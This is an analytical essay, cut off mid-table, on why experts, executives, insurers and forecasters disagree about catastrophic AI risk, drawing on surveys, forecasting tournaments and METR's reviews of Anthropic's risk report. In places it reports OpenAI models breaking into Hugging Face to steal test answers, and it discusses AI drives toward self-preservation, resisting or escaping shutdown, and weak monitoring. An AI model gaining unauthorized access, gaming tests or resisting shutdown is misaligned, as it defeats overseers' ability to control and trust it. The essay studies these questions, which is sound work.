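Insurers have a financial incentive to judge catastrophic risk accurately, since they lose money if they charge too little to cover it. However, Anthropic warns in a filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that its own policy may not provide "sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

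Insurance is already falling short for ordinary losses. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also promised to cover some of other parties' losses without any upper limit, and the cost of insuring its directors and officers against lawsuits is rising. Higher premiums for that insurance show that insurers expect more or larger claims, but not whether they expect those claims to come from copyright disputes, shareholder lawsuits or something worse.

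AI is hard to insure partly because one fault can harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $10 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, like house fires in different cities, the insurer expects about 10 claims a year, totaling $100 million. It will rarely see more than 20, so $200 million is nearly always enough. Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and that there is a 1% chance each year that it fails for all of them together. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer needs $10 billion to cover a failure.

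An insurer may sensibly refuse the second business even if it thinks a failure very unlikely. An insurer that refuses to cover AI, or adds a clause excluding it, therefore doesn't necessarily think the risk is high. It may be unable to pay the claims if it is wrong, or have too little experience of AI losses to set a price.

Insurers' prices don't reflect the risk of extinction. Every policy has a limit, and the insurer pays no more than that however large the damage. After an extinction, nobody would be left to file a claim. Even an insurer who shared Yampolskiy's beliefs would therefore have no reason to charge extra for that risk.

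Insurance could provide much more evidence about smaller disasters. The median LEAP expert thinks it more likely than not that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. That should worry insurers a good deal, especially because some may already be covering AI losses unintentionally. The industry uses the term "silent AI" for losses that ordinary policies cover because their wording neither mentions nor excludes AI.

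The cyber chief at the insurer Liberty treated Anthropic's warning as "a signal", according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*. An executive disillusioned with AI would have been more likely to dismiss it. But insurers are unusual users of technology because doubt is part of their job. They can earn more when customers are frightened, and they lose money when they underestimate a danger. A company that has rebuilt its customer service around an AI model has an incentive to play down the risk.

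### Confidence, a shorter horizon or a different question?

Business people may seem less worried than researchers for any of three reasons. They may be more certain that AI is safe, as the trough predicts. They may be thinking about the next few years, or they may be making a decision that the risk of extinction wouldn't change.

A shorter time horizon is the best-supported explanation. The Forum's respondents ranked AI very differently over ten years than over two, and the LEAP experts' estimates of catastrophe also rise steeply as the period gets longer. An executive could agree with those experts and still leave catastrophe out of a plan that ends in 2030, because a recession or a cyberattack is far more likely before then.

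The kind of decision matters most for investors and insurers, who would often make the same choices at a p(doom) of 0.1% as at 10%. It probably matters for executives too. A retailer that declines to use AI doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of human extinction, but it may lose customers to a rival. Its purchase of an AI system suggests that its managers think the technology is safe enough for their business, but is no evidence that they think it is safe for humanity.

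Overconfidence has the least direct evidence, mainly the 58% of chief executives who said "never" in 2023. LEAP's economists and industry professionals forecast much the same AI progress as its computer scientists, but the institute chose them for their expertise, so they are not typical business users. The trough could still hold for questions that executives deal with every day, such as how often a model makes serious mistakes and whether somebody needs to check its work. On those questions, the horizon is short for everyone and the answer affects the decision. If business users were still much surer than the people who built and tested the model, overconfidence would be the most likely reason.

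## Does knowing the arguments about AI risk matter more than workplace?

AI experts who know the arguments about catastrophic risk tend to worry about it more than those who don't, and in the surveys so far this difference is larger than the one between industry and universities. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a higher median probability than those who had thought little, while workplace made no difference. But when respondents divided 100 points among possible outcomes, both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad one.

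Time spent thinking is only a rough measure of knowledge. Field asked about knowledge more directly in a survey published in February 2025, emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, then rated their agreement with nine statements about advanced AI.

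### Tools and agents

Field found that certain answers tended to go together, and described two views. On the "AI as controllable tool" view, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off if they misbehave, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. On the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, so researchers should worry about catastrophe.

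These are clusters of beliefs, not of people. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents must hold a mixture of the two views. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both views if they put the risk at 2%, found that worrying, and thought that people who say 50% are exaggerating, though Field did not ask for probabilities.

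The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety concepts. One concept was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

### Instrumental convergence

Field pays most attention to "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates it with a machine that has to fetch coffee. The machine can't fetch anything if it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep running even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to a machine that makes paperclips. Money, information and computing power are also useful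 for almost any goal. If the idea is right, we can partly predict what an advanced AI system will try to do without knowing its final goal, and turning it off may be harder than it sounds.

According to Field's summary, only 21% of the experts had heard of the term. The detailed results show slightly more familiarity, with 21% knowing it well or fairly well and 63% having either never heard of it or only heard of it. Among academics, 70% were in the latter group.

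Most respondents could have reached the conclusion without knowing the term. Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

### What the averages can bear

The table shows the average agreement with five of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
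|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Field does not give the number of people behind each average, but the averages can be used to estimate it. Those for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh (11 ÷ 7 rounds to 1.57, for instance), which suggests that seven people answered. The same reasoning gives about 55 academics and 14 people in industry.

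With group sizes, we can estimate how large a gap chance would typically produce. This is the standard error of the difference:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1/first group + 1/second group)

On the first statement, the average answers from industry and academics differed by 0.30. The answers had an overall standard deviation of 1.19, so the standard error of that gap is 1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/55), or about 0.36. A gap usually has to reach about two standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so this one is no evidence that people in industry are more dismissive. The two groups don't differ clearly on the other eight statements either, where the largest gap is about 1.3 standard errors.

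However, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Field would have needed about 126 people in each group for a gap of 0.30 to equal two standard errors.

Safety researchers, by contrast, averaged 1.70 points below academics on the first statement, a gap of about 3.6 standard errors. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large, even with only seven people. But most of the safety researchers came from a single program, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey. Field ran the survey while taking part in the fellowship. The calculation treats the seven as independent examples of what safety researchers think, but those who applied to the same program and then worked alongside each other are not independent.

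The table also casts some doubt on how much knowing about instrumental convergence matters. Safety researchers knew the idea far better than academics did, but they were only slightly more likely, by less than one standard error, to agree that self-preservation drives will emerge, a claim close to what the idea predicts. The two groups differed much more on whether existing methods can produce AGI and whether AGI is too far away to worry about. The main reason safety researchers worry more may therefore be that they expect powerful AI sooner. Given how fast AI has improved, the academics' answers about timing are the most likely to have changed since.

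Across the whole sample, people more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. The seven safety researchers could account for most of it. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, the correlation in the whole sample would be about −0.17 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the others. Repeating the analysis among academics alone would show whether the link exists outside the safety group.

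### Which comes first?

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the safety research rather than from disagreeing with it. This surely happens. After reading further, for example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers decided that his objections were the ones that occur to everyone first.

But worry can also come before knowledge. People who fear an AI catastrophe have more reason to read about it than people who think the subject is science fiction. Grace and colleagues give this warning about their own comparison of people who had thought more and less about AI.

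Joining a community may also lead people both to learn the arguments and to worry more. A student who applies for a safety fellowship is probably somewhat worried already. The student then spends weeks with people who share the worry and use terms like "instrumental convergence". By the end, the student knows the terms and is more worried, perhaps because of the arguments and perhaps because everyone else is worried. The frontier-company researchers interviewed in 2025 also described colleagues who mostly shared their views.

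A single survey can't separate these explanations, because it measures knowledge and worry at the same time. A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether their concern changes. It should rise if knowledge raises concern, but reading the arguments alone should have little effect if worry mostly comes before knowledge or depends on the people around them.

### What happens when people hear the arguments?

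Field included a small experiment of this sort. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. In one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why an AI system might pursue the wrong objective. Another came from Bill Joy's warning about the dangers of other technologies, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future of AI. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

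Concern rose slightly after respondents read the passages, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages did not differ clearly in their effects. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some plainly understood what they read and rejected it. One complained of naive extrapolation "from a graph/set of datapoints".

The experiment is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, which is a small addition to years of professional work.

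Researchers can accept an argument about AI risk without prioritizing work on the problem. Grace and colleagues showed some respondents a summary of Russell's case that an advanced AI system may follow its instructions to the letter and still produce a result nobody wanted. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

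Longer exposure to the arguments had a larger effect at a Harvard event in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk by Nate Soares on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

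The attendees were already worried before Soares spoke. The survey asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range before the talk and the 60% to 80% range afterward. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people did not change their answer. The table shows which attendees changed theirs.

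| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, as we would expect if the arguments were new to them. Their confidence also rose by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. The fall among self-described experts is based on only two people.

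Before the event, however, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who didn't. This seems to contradict Field's finding, but who chose to attend may explain the difference. People came for at least two reasons, interest in the subject and worry about it. Newcomers who came to an evening talk with that title were probably far more worried than newcomers who stayed at home, which would hide a link between knowledge of the arguments and risk estimates in the wider population. Workplace made no clear difference either, since the 25 attendees from academia answered much like the 64 others.

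Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't show how much of the change the arguments caused. Attendees answered anonymously, but they may still have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote the study. It would be useful to test a similar audience after an equally good speaker argued that the risk is small. If newcomers in that audience moved just as far in the other direction, the Harvard result would mostly show that newcomers are easy to persuade.

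*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll of the American public by AI Impacts, asked participants for their probability of an AI catastrophe before and after they read one argument for worrying. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and seven raised it. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, for an average rise of about 1.3%. As a check, the pollsters included a fake argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. They were not experts, but their answers suggest that a change of mind may not always reflect learning.

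### People who know the arguments still disagree

AI safety leaders know the arguments about AI risk as well as anyone. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and thinkers in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question about the next 100 years, the median estimate was 5%.

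The gap can't show that knowing the arguments leads to high estimates. People rarely build a career on preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely, and someone who had studied the arguments and found them weak would probably not have been at the summit. Critics also complained that the organizers had chosen guests partly for holding a particular set of views.

The extent of the leaders' disagreement is more surprising. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50%. Part of the spread came from the wording, since some leaders did not count a loss of control as disempowerment if human values went on shaping the future. But people who had read the same books and attended the same meetings still gave very different estimates.

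Philosophers who have studied instrumental convergence disagree about it too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its defenders run together three claims:

- Power would help an AI system achieve many different goals.
- Many AI systems would therefore try to get power.
- They would seek so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help most people get what they want, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. Thorstad accepts that training can give AI systems goals their makers didn't intend. In one experiment, a system that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But Thorstad thinks such examples, which often involve very simple systems, fall far short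 of supporting the third claim, and that language models understand human values too well to make such mistakes.

Part of Thorstad's evidence is that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to consider giving everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster. The refusal shows that the model can recognize a bad plan when someone asks about it, but not how it would act while pursuing a goal. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers support the second claim on a small scale, since they gained unauthorized access as a means to an end, but what they did falls far short of what the third claim describes.

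Tarsney defends part of the idea. An AI system with randomly chosen goals would, in a precise mathematical sense, tend to prefer having more power to having less. But it is often impossible to tell which options give a system more power without knowing its goals, so the theory may predict little about what the system will do. The theory predicts more when the system could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the overall argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of AI.

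Thorstad and Tarsney would both get the highest score on Field's question about instrumental convergence. Neither treats the idea as proof that AI is likely to be catastrophic, and Thorstad would probably agree that the risks are overstated.

LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates are at opposite ends of the scale, are another example. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The paper finds that the two men agree about what AI can do today and that both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects good AI systems to block bad ones, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares keeping superintelligence safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine.

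The pattern held for the podcast's guests as a whole. Optimists and pessimists about extinction mostly disagreed about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. The study covers only what guests said on one podcast, which may differ from their private reasons, but it suggests that teaching everyone the same facts would leave much of the disagreement unresolved. Koçak and colleagues add that experts with opposing views also moved little closer together after months of structured discussion in an earlier project.

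### Is vocabulary a fair test?

Field measured people's knowledge of AI safety by asking how well they knew its terms. Critics of the AI safety community would say that this mostly measures who belongs to it.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas, focusing on its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They describe a typical path in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads a book about superintelligence, follows the forums, and takes a job at a technology company to reduce the risks of AI. In their view, the community's culture fuses its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to warn that close networks, shared jargon and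 heavy reliance on reputation could make the community's range of views too narrow.

On this account, people learn the terms and the beliefs together, so we should expect the two to be correlated. The account also makes an academic's ignorance of the terms easier to excuse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities. An academic who reads only the main machine-learning journals could easily miss it.

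The word "safety" is also ambiguous. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that people in the field tend to use it for something narrower than preventing harm from AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and notes that neighboring fields often use the same terms for different purposes. A researcher who has spent ten years studying why medical AI fails could score badly on Field's test and still know a great deal about how AI causes harm.

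In Field's results, 43% of the experts had never heard of the term "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard of it. It means adjusting a model until its average error on the training data is as small as possible, which is roughly how engineers train most AI models, so many of these experts had presumably done it for years. Someone can likewise understand why a machine might resist being switched off without knowing the philosophical term for it.

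A skeptic could also use Field's reasoning to argue the opposite. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts, so the skeptic could say that concern comes from not knowing how AI works. The evidence for that is weak, but it is the same kind of evidence that Field uses. In other fields, too, the effect of knowledge depends on what people learn. Toxicologists worry less than the public about small doses of chemicals because their training covers doses, whereas a course on industrial accidents might have made them worry more.

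The critics' case has limits. Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community sustains its beliefs, which doesn't show that the beliefs are wrong. Physicists also learn their terms and theories together. An expert who has never come across instrumental convergence probably hasn't read much of the case for catastrophic risk, since the idea is central to it. Field's questions are therefore a reasonable way to find people who haven't met the arguments, but they don't do well at distinguishing people who find the arguments convincing from people who have studied them and disagree.

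In a better survey, respondents would explain in plain words why an AI system might resist being switched off and give the best objection they know. Graders would score the answers without seeing respondents' workplaces or risk estimates. The survey could also include a made-up term to catch people who claim to know every term they're shown. If academics who explained both the argument and the objection well were still more worried than colleagues who couldn't, community membership would be a less likely explanation for their greater worry.

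## How can evidence be told apart from institutional position?

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed blamed the divide between frontier companies and universities on both evidence and position, but they could only guess how much each contributes. A better way to find out is to track people's estimates when their information or workplace changes, and to check whose forecasts come true. The table lists four such tests.

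| Test | If the gap comes from evidence | If it comes from position |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups exchange their reasons | The gap shrinks | The gap stays |
| New evidence becomes public | Outsiders move toward the group that already had it | Each group reads the news in its own way |
| Forecasts come due | The better-informed group is more accurate | Neither group is reliably more accurate |
| People gain access or change jobs | Estimates change when people see the evidence | Estimates change when people join, whatever they see |

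Forecasters have tried the exchange of reasons most thoroughly, though with AI experts and superforecasters instead of company researchers and academics.

### The 2022 tournament

A disagreement that survives discussion is not proof of bias. The mathematician Robert Aumann did prove that people who start with the same probabilities and update them correctly can't go on disagreeing if their current estimates are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on). But people may not start with the same probabilities, as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out. Two honest people with different assumptions about how often the world changes suddenly could share all their evidence and still disagree.

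The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants made forecasts alone and then joined groups of their own type before superforecasters and experts debated each other. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. The table shows the final medians, as Hadshar reports them. About 30 AI specialists answered the questions in the table.

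| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's view after four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. A forecaster who was wrong about 2100 would not face embarrassment for a very long time.

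The discussion may also have been too limited to change minds. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* complained that anonymous teammates left hasty notes and that they waited more than a week for feedback. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Recruitment may explain why the tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe by 2100, while in 2026 LEAP's experts gave 5% for much the same event. The rapid progress in AI between the two forecasts should, on its own, have raised the figure.

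Different expectations about when AGI will arrive account for only part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it.

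### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute then ran a smaller and more intensive exchange in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 skeptics and 11 "concerned" participants spent eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts from the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

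Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
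|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence owed much to the news. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of a fact relevant to the argument, namely how often other species died out after humans appeared.

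Ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for the disagreement that remained. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Both sides also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group.

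The two sides disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. They also differed over how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The difficulty of killing the last survivors can't explain much of the gap, because the median forecasts that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity were still 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics.

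The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Many skeptics therefore thought AI was very dangerous but expected the danger to come much later.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to broader worldviews. The skeptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Neither starting point is information that only one side had, and neither obviously depends on where someone works.

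The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. If it happened, the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. But because the skeptics thought it so unlikely, learning whether it happened would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

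In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is closer than any argument to the demonstrations the skeptics wanted, although escaping a test is different from resisting shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

Colleagues' opinions mattered too. Among the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk, and for the concerned group it was whether respected alignment researchers would. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information, but it could also be simple deference. Colleagues' beliefs are both part of an expert's institutional position and a form of evidence, so no test can separate the two completely.

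Experts outside AI can be stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had done joint research with an opponent whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

The project's main limitation as evidence about workplace influence is that participants exchanged arguments and public evidence but not companies' unpublished results. The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly. The project shows that a large disagreement can survive a serious exchange of reasons, but a disagreement that comes from confidential evidence might end quickly if companies shared that evidence.

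### When everyone gets the same news

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can test whether new public evidence changes their views. Comparing two surveys of different people can't show whether anyone changed their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that a consistent panel may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

Panelists judged how much AI will have affected society by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 (wave 1) and again in April and May 2026 (wave 8). They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 one of the century (electricity), level 9 one of the millennium (agriculture) and level 10 something comparable to the rise of humans. The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times, from the Forecasting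 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81. We would expect roughly this pattern if evidence drove the changes, because superforecasters follow the news closely and had more catching up to do than the experts. But superforecasters could also have changed their answers because they saw the experts' published answers from wave 1.

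Participants disagreed a good deal about what the news meant, which the averages don't show. Between the two waves, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The remaining 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast.

Superforecasters now expect some kinds of AI progress sooner than experts do. Their median forecast for when an AI model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In 2022, they were more doubtful than the experts about AI progress. They seem to have been persuaded by results that anyone can check, but not by arguments about catastrophe.

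The published comparison doesn't show whether experts' p(doom) changed, because a technology could reach level 10 by ending disease or by ending humanity. It also combines experts from all professions. LEAP asked about catastrophe in wave 9, so a later wave could repeat that question.

Analyzing the panel's 20 or so employees of leading companies separately would allow a sharper test. If they gave higher estimates because they had already seen unpublished results, outsiders should raise their estimates when those results come out, while the insiders' estimates should hardly move. If the insiders' estimates rose just as much, early access would be a poor explanation for the original gap.

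### Keeping score

If one group understands AI better, its forecasts should be more accurate. By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
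| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so more. This counts in the experts' favor, but the four results are closer to one success than to four because they all reflect the same surprise, which was how fast language models improved.

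The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute counted all the questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Experts were further off than superforecasters on green technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect technology to advance quickly, which was right for AI but wrong for carbon capture.

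The most accurate short-term forecasters were not clearly more or less worried about long-term catastrophe than the least accurate. A survey of forecasts for 2025 would be less suited to this comparison because it included few unworried people. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the survey's respondents gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from highly capable AI.

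Even a perfect record of forecasting AI benchmarks would be little evidence that someone can forecast extinction. Two people can agree about every benchmark until 2030 and still disagree about whether people can control AI and whether a failure would kill everyone. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described the field in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

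Waiting until 2100 wouldn't help much either, because both groups expect humanity to survive AI until then. The experts' 3% implies a 97% chance of survival, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies a 99.62% chance. If humanity does survive, someone who initially found the two estimates equally credible should favor the superforecasters' estimate by only about 51 to 49.

The outcomes of long-range forecasts weren't yet known, so the tournament scored participants on how well they predicted each other's answers. Those who scored well gave much lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% overall but 0.24% in the top-scoring fifth, which was only five people. Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

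This score partly measures social position. Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have scored well because they knew their colleagues, not because they knew more about AI.

### What outsiders learn when a company lets them in

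Outside reviewers can sometimes see a company's private evidence without joining its staff, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's claims. Their judgments help separate the effect of seeing that evidence from the effect of working for the company.

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the report covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

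METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. This is good evidence that private information can change an informed outsider's judgment, although METR still thought the overall risk was low.

Reviewers also saw non-public material for METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). They did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research was very low. In both cases, the company's official assessment was more reassuring than the reviewers thought the evidence justified, which counts against the idea that companies always exaggerate the danger.

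METR is only one organization, however, and its staff chose to work on AI risk, so they may be quicker than a skeptical professor to see weakness in a monitoring system. Anthropic also decided what to show them. A stronger test would give the same withheld examples to several reviewers, including academics who doubt the risk, and record each person's estimate before and after reading. If everyone's estimates changed in the same direction by similar amounts, the change would probably be due to the evidence rather than to the reviewers' positions.

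### Before and after a new job

Studies that follow people from one employer to another would test the effect of position most directly. Field and colleagues interviewed four former company researchers, but those interviews can't provide this test because nobody recorded the researchers' views before they joined or while they worked there. LEAP could provide it by comparing members' forecasts before and after they change employers, although probably few do so in any one year.

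In one hypothetical result of such a study, researchers across the field put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% on average. People about to join a particular company put it at 6%, and after two years there they put it at 10%.

Comparing these figures fairly requires converting them to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Evidence that doubles one person's odds should double another's if they interpret it the same way, though their probabilities may rise by different numbers of percentage points. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns this multiplication into addition, so equal distances on the log-odds scale represent equally strong evidence.

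| Group | Estimate | Odds | Log-odds |
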